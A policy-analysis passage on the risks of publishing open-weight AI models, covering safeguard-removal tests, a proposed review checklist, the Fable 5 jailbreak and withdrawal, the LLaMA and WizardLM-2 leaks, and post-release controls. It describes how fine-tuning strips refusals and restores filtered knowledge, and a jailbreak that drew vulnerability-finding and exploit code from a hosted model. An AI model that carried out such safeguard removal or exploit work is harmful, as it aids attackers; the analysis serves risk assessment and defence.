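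The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the malicious versions did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI then published the weights, after a delay for extra safety tests. It gave considerable weight to marginal risk, meaning the risk the release would add to that from existing models. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI had not tried to make the competing models as dangerous as possible, so they could probably be made more dangerous than the comparison suggests.

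Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in that reasoning. If the standard is that each release be only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can still reach a dangerous level. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the standard a moving target and object that OpenAI made the decision without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

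### From test scores to misuse

None of these experiments followed a real attacker. They measured whether a model answers questions, predicts text or solves puzzles, but a person who wants to cause harm also needs materials, skill and time, so the tests may overstate the danger. They may also understate it, because a better attack could succeed where the tested ones failed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated users. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power, which should confine the risk mostly to well-resourced groups. But one group can remove the safeguards and share the modified model, which others can then use without knowing how to alter models themselves. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards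 have appeared since its release, according to Özcan and colleagues.

Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that people will modify published models for criminal purposes and share the modified versions. It doesn't establish how much a language model would help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, because success in such an attack depends on much more than the model's output.

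A safeguard can still reduce the value of notice by delaying attackers. If it kept the faulty model in the worked example harmless for the first month, notice would avoid 0.275 months of harm instead of 0.30. Notice would remain worth more for open weights than for hosted access unless the safeguard held for at least ten and a half months. No experiment has measured how many months a safeguard lasts. The 17-hour figure in *Deep Ignorance* excludes the time needed to collect dangerous training material, which might be far longer. None of the refusal defences came close to lasting ten and a half months.

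### What a review of open weights has to include

OpenAI accepts in its model card that a review of an open-weight release has to test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists worst-case testing, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities for open-weight models.

The experiments suggest what such a review would cover.

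| Question | Test | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| What will the model do without refusals? | Repeat the dangerous-capability tests on a copy that no longer refuses | The weights, fine-tuning access or an altered copy from the developer |
| How capable could a skilled attacker make it? | Train copies to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity | The weights or broad fine-tuning access, specialist data and computing power |
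| Can users restore knowledge the developer left out? | Fine-tune on the missing subject, and supply texts or a search tool | The above, and details of what the developer filtered |
| Do the safeguards survive ordinary use? | Fine-tune on harmless data and test again | The weights or fine-tuning access |
| What does the release add to existing models? | Run the same tests on other open-weight models, altered in the same way | Enough computing power to repeat the work for each model |

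Reviewers can run many of these tests through a fine-tuning service, without the weights, if the developer lifts its usual limits on training data. Reviewers of a hosted model can skip most of the tests unless the host also sells fine-tuning.

These tests take longer than tests of a hosted product. *TamperBench* ran 40 trials of each of nine attacks, or 360 runs, for each small model, but only 30 trials of one or two attacks on its two larger models. The reviewer also needs engineers who can train models well, since a clumsy attack will make weak safeguards look strong. The developer could run the tests and hand over the results, as OpenAI could have done with gpt-oss, but a government would then depend on the company to attack its own product seriously.

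With early notice, reviewers can start testing before the developer finishes the model. OpenAI ran its own tests on a near-final version with similar abilities. However, comparisons with other models go out of date quickly. SecureBio's analysis left out two Chinese open-weight models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, because they came out after the analysis was complete.

The reviewer must then decide how bad a result has to be to justify action. Tse and colleagues recommend setting the warning level lower for open weights, because there is no host to reduce some of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may use open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A developer that publishes the weights of a model closely related to its hosted one may make both easier to attack.

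Timing also limits what a reviewer can ask the developer to fix. Better refusals take relatively little work to add, but an attacker can remove them. Filtering the training data lasts longer but has to happen before or during training. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a filter's failure only at the end of a long training run and have to start over. A government that gets the model 30 days before release, the longest period of early access in the American order, can ask the developer to hold back the weights or offer hosted access instead. To influence what goes into the training data, it would need to hear about the model before training begins.

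## Cases of models withdrawn, restricted or delayed

The worked example assumed a host would withdraw a faulty model after a month and a half. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it, because the US government had ordered the company to block foreigners from using it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the United States used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

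### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given government officials Fable's launch date several times in advance and that they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK AI Security Institute were among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

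Two days after the launch, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening and the next morning.

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls officials about the jailbreak |
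| 12 June, morning | Officials try for hours to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
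| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the directive. According to Nolan, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic says the government cited a national security threat but gave no details. In both accounts, persuasion failed, and the government got the model offline because it found a legal power over the company and the company was technically able to comply.

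Anthropic complied less than five hours after the directive arrived. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them. At the download rate gpt-oss-120b later reached, that would mean about 300,000 downloads, though one user can account for many of them. The same directive might have stopped further downloads from Anthropic's own page.

The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. A host can block some users and keep a model running for the rest, but only using distinctions its systems already record, and Anthropic's systems didn't record citizenship.

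*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) describes the first, narrower relaxation, a letter of 26 June that allowed Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. The letter came two weeks after the ban on everyone. The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

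### How serious the fault was

Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak revealed very little. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models.

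If that is right, the marginal risk was close to zero, so the withdrawal prevented almost nothing. Anyone who wanted this kind of help could still have got it from Kimi, which nobody could switch off. Anthropic is not a neutral judge. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ordinarily ask.

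The government's case is harder to assess because its letter did not describe the threat. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same risk because none surpassed Mythos in capability. That argument concerns what the model might do if its safeguards failed badly, and the Amazon report could have worried officials as a sign of weak safeguards even if the results themselves were harmless. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what the suspicion was based on.

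Anthropic could fix the fault for every user at once, whatever its size. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model. The company concedes that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. A developer that had published the weights could have offered the classifier as a download, but anyone who wanted to attack software would have left it out.

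### A legal power built for other things

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets its export office confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first writing a new rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of that office, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The department threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

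The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreign nationals of every country. The department also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

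The larger difficulty is the definition of "export". Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if it amounts to a "release". Someone using a hosted model sends prompts and gets answers but never sees the weights. The export office stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

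The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. According to the essay, this reply is weak because engineers can also, with effort, reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, and the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export.

Handing over the weights would probably count as a release, so the legal theory fits open-weight publication better than the hosted service the government applied it to. However, officials would have to act before the weights were published.

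On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for its evidence and legal reasoning. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability and whether the department had judged all models by one standard. A customer sued on 23 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department ended the controls a week later, in a letter stating that a licence was "no longer required".

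So a government got a hosted model taken down in a day without a law written for that purpose. That might be harder next time if a company challenged the letter in court instead of obeying it.

### What the withdrawal cost

Anthropic wrote that it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models stayed online, but some users had already built work around the recalled one.

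Legion, the customer that sued, is an American firm that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers. It claimed harm that was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and argued that the market moves too fast for it to recover the competitive position it lost while the model was unavailable. As a plaintiff, Legion had good reason to describe its losses in such terms. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, which limits how much anyone could have come to depend on it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model. Axios reports that allied countries lost some of their cyber capability while Mythos 5 was unavailable.

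Foreign governments and companies also drew conclusions about relying on American hosts. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

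Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the ban. Only the timing and advertising can have been responses, since nobody trains such a model overnight. But their broader point is relevant to how well withdrawal works. If customers react to a shutdown by moving to weights they can keep, the next shutdown will reach fewer of them, and a government that orders shutdowns often may gradually lose the power to cut off access.

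These costs complicate the comparison between release modes. The worked example counted only the harm a faulty hosted model does before its host withdraws it. Withdrawal also disrupts everyone who was using the model properly, and a fault caught before launch spares them that. Let c be the cost of one withdrawal, measured in months of harm from the faulty model. Notice for a hosted model then avoids:

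p × d × (h × D + c)

With the original figures, this equals the 0.30 for open weights once c reaches 10.5, meaning that the disruption is as bad as ten and a half months of the harm itself. That seems far too high for a model that helps attackers break into hospitals. It is quite possible for a jailbreak as minor as the one Anthropic describes, though a reviewer who found such a fault before launch would have had little reason to stop the model's release.

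Both parties acted afterwards as if advance work on hosted models was worthwhile. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards. It also promised to assign its engineers to help the testers. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release.

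### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch a model while Fable 5 was offline. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the company had been discussing the release with the administration since before the Fable directive, and officials had been able to preview what the model could do.

On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, OpenAI met with officials, and the administration then agreed to a broad launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates the public release to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

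OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), and Executive Order 14409 had made early access optional. But OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's model, and one person familiar with that episode had already described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". It is unclear how freely OpenAI chose. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

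The two cases are comparable because both involve hosted American models within a single month. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview. Fable 5 was available to the public at launch, was then withdrawn, and returned 22 days after launch. General users had a shorter wait for GPT-5.6, and nobody had to remove it from a product. Holding a model back before launch therefore did less damage than withdrawing it afterwards. This supports early review for hosted models as well, a point that tends to be missing from the simplest version of the argument about open weights.

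### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

Developers have twice tried to take back weights already in circulation. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a non-commercial licence. One week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a link to a BitTorrent copy on the message board 4chan.

Meta asked Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub to remove copies of LLaMA and a tool for downloading them. The requests got the named pages taken down but could not remove the copies on BitTorrent, so the model remained available throughout. Within days, programmers had LLaMA's smaller versions running on ordinary laptops.

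Then, on 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published the weights of a better successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leaked files still exist, but whatever extra risk they posed had mostly gone by then. This real case matches the row in the worked example where a comparable model appears after four months.

On 15 April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a group of models fine-tuned from existing open-weight ones. About a day later they took it down, explaining that they had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing Microsoft required before a release. By then other people had the files. Copies were back on Hugging Face within roughly a day of the removal, and commercial services later offered the largest published version through their own APIs.

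Microsoft was in a weaker legal position than Meta. It had published WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets recipients share copies and that the publisher cannot revoke, so those who put the model back online were within their rights. Meta could at least claim that the people sharing LLaMA had broken its terms, but the outcome was much the same.

Together with Fable 5, these cases support the claim that nobody can recall published weights. WizardLM-2 is the clearer example because the developer noticed its error almost immediately and acted at once, but even a day was too long to keep the weights from spreading.

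The LLaMA and WizardLM-2 cases provide much less evidence about harm. WizardLM-2 was a modified version of models that were already public, and the toxicity testing Microsoft omitted measures things like abusive language, so the omission might have made no difference. Advance notice to a government would have helped little in either case, because Meta had no plan to publish LLaMA freely and a routine internal checklist would have caught Microsoft's omission.

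### Delays before publication

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss twice before releasing it. The first delay, in June 2025, was for research reasons. On 11 July, with publication planned for the following week, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it again without giving a new date. He wrote that OpenAI needed time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

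The delay therefore kept users waiting about three weeks. Altman didn't specify the planned tests in his announcement, so they may not have been the worst-case tests that OpenAI later described. The delay does show that a company can still postpone a launch that is days away when it wants to. OpenAI made that decision by itself, and there is no sign that any government asked for it.

Mistral planned from the start to delay publishing the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. It announced the model and opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that the company set 27 October for publishing the weights and said that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would first test a version with fewer safety restrictions. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the weights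 appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October. This was two days later than planned but still within the month, as Mistral had promised.

Mistral also advertised that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which by its own measurement is the best result among open models. Fine-tuning easily removes refusals, so that figure won't hold for long after release. Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted its safeguards in response.

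It is less clear what the testers could have changed. Mistral named the publication date when it announced the model, before the promised tests were complete. Thinking Machines proposed a staged release, in which publication would depend on the results of each earlier step. A fixed date makes that harder, because a company that has promised its weights to customers and investors will be embarrassed to withhold them. Mistral could have postponed publication, as OpenAI did, and perhaps would have if the test results had been alarming.

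The recent staged releases compare as follows, with gpt-oss as an earlier case that had no hosted stage.

| Model | First stage | Full release | Gap | Did a government have notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | Weights, 5 August 2025 | None | None known |
| GPT-5.6 | Hosted preview for about 20 companies, 26 June 2026 | General hosted access, 9 July | 13 days | Yes, and it tested the model |
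| GLM-5.3 | Presentation without weights, 14 August 2026 | Weights, 28 August | 14 days | None known for the weights |
| Mistral Large 4 | Preview through the API, 6 October 2026 | Weights, 29 October | 23 days | Yes, by Mistral's account of its plans |

The entry for GLM-5.3 needs some caution because Z.ai may well have told Chinese officials something about the model, whether or not it told them about the weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China requires companies to pass a security assessment and file with the country's internet regulator before they offer a public AI service. Every other government could have learned from the announcement of 14 August that publication was likely. In that sense, a staged release gives notice even to governments that the developer would never think to contact, though a government that only reads the announcement gets no more access than any customer.

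All three gaps in 2026 were shorter than the 30 days of early access that the American order allows. In Commey's illustration, a head start as long as Mistral's 23 days would give defenders about a 14% chance of preparing in time. The chance rises fastest at first and then levels off, reaching about 60% at six months and 70% at a year.

### What a handful of cases can establish

A single example is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. WizardLM-2 shows that even a developer that acts promptly may be unable to take weights back, and Fable 5 shows that a government can still have power over a hosted model after launch. Seven or eight cases are nearly useless for estimating how often something happens or how large its effect is.

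If the worked example used Fable's three-day withdrawal time instead of a month and a half, notice would be worth about 120 times as much for open weights as for hosted models, rather than eight times. But that speed depended on Amazon happening to look and on officials believing the result was an emergency. A fault that no large company reports could remain in a hosted model for months. The case gives a lower limit on withdrawal time but is little guide to the average.

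The cases also differ in much more than release mode. LLaMA was far weaker than Fable 5, and in 2023 no American official had yet treated a language model as an export control matter. Meta was enforcing its licence, whereas Anthropic was obeying a government that threatened prosecution. These circumstances explain some of the difference in outcomes, but even the strongest government order probably could not have recovered the BitTorrent copies.

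Advance notice that works is also hard to see from outside. If a developer told officials about an open-weight model, heard their objections and quietly dropped the release, there would probably be no news story. Failures are therefore likely to be over-represented among the publicly known cases.

The events before 9 June may be the most instructive for the argument about notice. The US government knew the launch date and had taken part in testing, but it raised no objection until another company brought it a finding two days after the launch. Because the model was hosted, the government could still act then, though with considerable disruption for everyone. If the weights had been published, the same notice and testing would have left it with a jailbreak report and no way to switch the model off. No government used advance notice to stop or postpone any of the open-weight releases covered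 here, so how well that would work remains untested.

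## Measurements of how published weights spread and what can still be controlled

In the cases above, no government used notice to stop an open-weight release, but governments do act on models that are already public. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order the US government made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The order can't delete anybody else's copy, but it does reduce the number of places where the model runs. Measures like this give governments leverage besides notice if they also reduce harm, which depends on where the copies go and who runs them.

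### Downloads and derivatives

National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and are the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. A derivative is an altered version of an existing model, usually a fine-tuned one. The article also cites a US government finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

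Download counts are a poor measure of how many people have a model, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once can serve millions of customers with it. The totals also matter little for whether a developer can take a model back, since one copy outside the developer's control is enough for others to start sharing it again. Others were sharing WizardLM-2 again about a day after its withdrawal.

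Derivatives make a model harder to trace. After a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Cursor, an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Composer 2 would have kept working even if Hugging Face had later removed Kimi K2.5.

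New models can also reach many kinds of hardware at once. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their chips the day it came out. Adapting a model to unfamiliar chips normally takes days, so the chipmakers presumably had it beforehand. If so, DeepSeek gave several outside companies access to the model before publishing its weights. A government review would require the same kind of early access.

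### Where open-weight models run

OpenRouter is an American service that passes requests on to different AI models. In August 2026, 60% of the requests it received from the United States, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren (2026), citing the House investigation.

The figure misses people who run a model on their own machines, because their requests never reach OpenRouter. The committees warn that data from such services could "drastically understate" how widely Americans use Chinese open-weight models. The figure also misses companies that buy directly from a cloud provider or from a developer such as OpenAI. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately independent developers. The open-weight share of the whole market could therefore be higher or lower than 60%.

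Counting tokens also gives cheap models a larger share than counting spending would. Sinolytics puts the price of a million output tokens at $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. If every open-weight request had cost the lower price and every other request the higher one, open-weight models' 60% share of tokens would have been less than 2% of spending.

All the traffic OpenRouter measures goes through companies that host the models, and those companies can refuse to run a model. Airbnb told CNBC that it uses Chinese open-weight models only through certified providers based in the United States, so an American rule for hosts would cover its use. The rule wouldn't cover a criminal group running a model on its own servers, and OpenRouter's data can't show how common that is.

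### Expensive hardware and cheap rental

Few people own machines that can run the largest models, but those who rent such machines pay only for the time they use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported the cost of its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and roughly $85 with the closed models used for comparison.

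Real attacks may cost more, but still not much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Prices like these won't stop many criminals, so control depends on whether hosts check who their customers are and what they are doing. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can try another, perhaps in a different country.

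Smaller models weaken this control further. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. Even if every host refused to run a dangerous large model, a different model with similar abilities could probably run on a home computer about a year later.

### What each lever reaches

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning things that many users depend on and few companies supply, such as advanced chips. Other measures also work only on people who depend on something the government can control.

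| Lever | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from model hubs | People who want an easy download | People who have a copy or can find one elsewhere |
| Refusal by cloud hosts | Customers who rent computing power | Owners of suitable machines, customers of foreign hosts |
| Liability for hosts | Hosts with assets in the country | The same people, and hosts that expect no lawsuit |
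| Chip controls | Developers training new models, companies running large services | Users who already have enough hardware |
| Procurement bans | Government agencies and contractors | Most private companies, and criminals |
| Sanctions | The developer and businesses that deal with it | People using a free copy |
| Export controls on weights | Developers that have not yet published | Everyone who gets the weights after publication |

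Sharma notes that a ban on downloads may not be lawful, and that all the restrictions Congress has enacted on Chinese models so far work through the government's own purchasing. In December 2025, for instance, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House committees want to go further, by banning Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

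Political pressure can have an effect even without a ban. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". In 2025 Malaysia's government announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under pressure from the United States.

These measures mainly protect organisations that would otherwise have used the model. An agency that doesn't run a Chinese model can't be harmed by a flaw hidden in it. Companies can also take their own precautions. DoorDash, for example, told the committees that it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. But these measures do little to stop attackers, who are the main concern in the argument for advance notice. The committees cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in September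 and October 2026 used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, which neither purchasing rules nor company precautions would have prevented.

Making hosts liable would reach more people. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the Trump administration considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. Few companies could honestly give that guarantee, so the order might have effectively banned hosting these models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act. That is a reason to give hosts duties they can meet. If hosts drop the models, some customers will run the weights themselves, and no host will be able to notice misuse.

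Sanctions would put pressure on the developer, but they wouldn't affect existing copies of a model and might not prevent new releases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could sanction foreign models found to be stealing American intellectual property, according to OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. This could hurt a company like Moonshot, which gives its Kimi K3 model away but sells access through its own API and requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. The Commerce Department had already put Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations, but Zhipu still published GLM-5.3.

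Chip controls can limit the development of future models, but models that are already public will remain available even if the controls work perfectly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that the controls appear to have limited the computing power of Chinese companies but didn't stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China argues that the United States hasn't made full use of chip controls, since China still can't produce frontier chips in the quantities it wants and depends partly on foreign cloud services. In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to close that route with a rule against Chinese companies using AI chips remotely.

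Export controls on the weights themselves have to take effect before publication. Just Security objects that they would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. Officials can apply these controls only if they know a release is coming, so the controls depend on advance notice and can't replace it.

China may adopt such controls first. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes reported talks between the Chinese commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of model weights abroad. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply for now but is making clear that it can. Such controls would give the Chinese government leverage over the most widely used open-weight models.

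### How much a later measure would have to achieve

The worked example gives a sense of how effective a measure after publication has to be to match advance notice. Suppose nobody reviews the faulty model before release. After a month and a half, officials learn of the fault and persuade hosts to stop running the model. Let s be the share of the harm that this prevents over the remaining 10.5 months. The expected harm avoided is then:

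0.05 × s × 10.5 = 0.525s

Notice avoided 0.30 months of harm. Refusal by hosts would avoid the same amount if about 57% of the harm depended on hosts that cooperate, but only about 0.05 months if a tenth of it did.

The 60% from OpenRouter is the share of one service's American traffic that goes to open-weight models, not an estimate of s. For serious misuse, s may be quite low, because people planning a crime have more reason than most to avoid a host that keeps records.

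Any value of s above zero refutes the claim that notice is the only leverage. But the weaker claim, that notice is worth more for open weights, holds even if s is 57%. The open-weight model would then do as much harm as six months of unrestricted use, compared with 1.5 months for a hosted model, so notice would be worth four times as much.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The value of notice also depends on how soon a comparable model appears. Researchers usually estimate this by finding an older closed model that an open-weight model matches, then counting the months between the two. Epoch AI and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used different indexes, each combining many benchmarks. UK AISI used 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

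| Estimate by | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available on each day, January to May 2026 | General abilities | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General abilities | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
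| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | At least 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months, which fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyber tasks when it was new. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests, and the networks have no defenders.

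Epoch's four-month estimate uses a lenient rule that counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch gives two reasons the real gap may be larger still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers tune them to the public ones, and leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

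The choice of dates can change the measured gap between models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. National Law Review reports that CAISI judged it comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, a model "about six months" older. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 came out four months later, in June, so the longer figure may run to the date of the evaluation in July.

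A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the best closed model is. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index when it came out, matching a model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

### Whether a closed launch is warning enough

One could object that a government doesn't need separate notice of each open-weight release. If open-weight models follow closed ones by a few months, a government that watches closed launches already knows roughly what will soon be public. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

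Events in 2026 give this objection some support. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. In June, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that open models could soon gain similar abilities, and quoted a senior UK AISI official's estimate that they might be only five to seven months behind. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

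Other tests make the forecast look less accurate. Epoch's cyber index puts GLM-5.3, released in August, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That was January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The American developer may also have had a commercial interest in drawing attention to a free competitor.

The lag still compares well with a formal notice period as a head start for defenders. With the same illustrative rates as before, Commey's formula gives defenders a 50% chance of preparing in time with four months and 63% with seven, compared with 18% for thirty days. The longer head start helps only defenders who can use the closed model or learn what it has found.

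The trend is much less useful for predicting when a particular model will arrive. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek published the first really capable open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. UK AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

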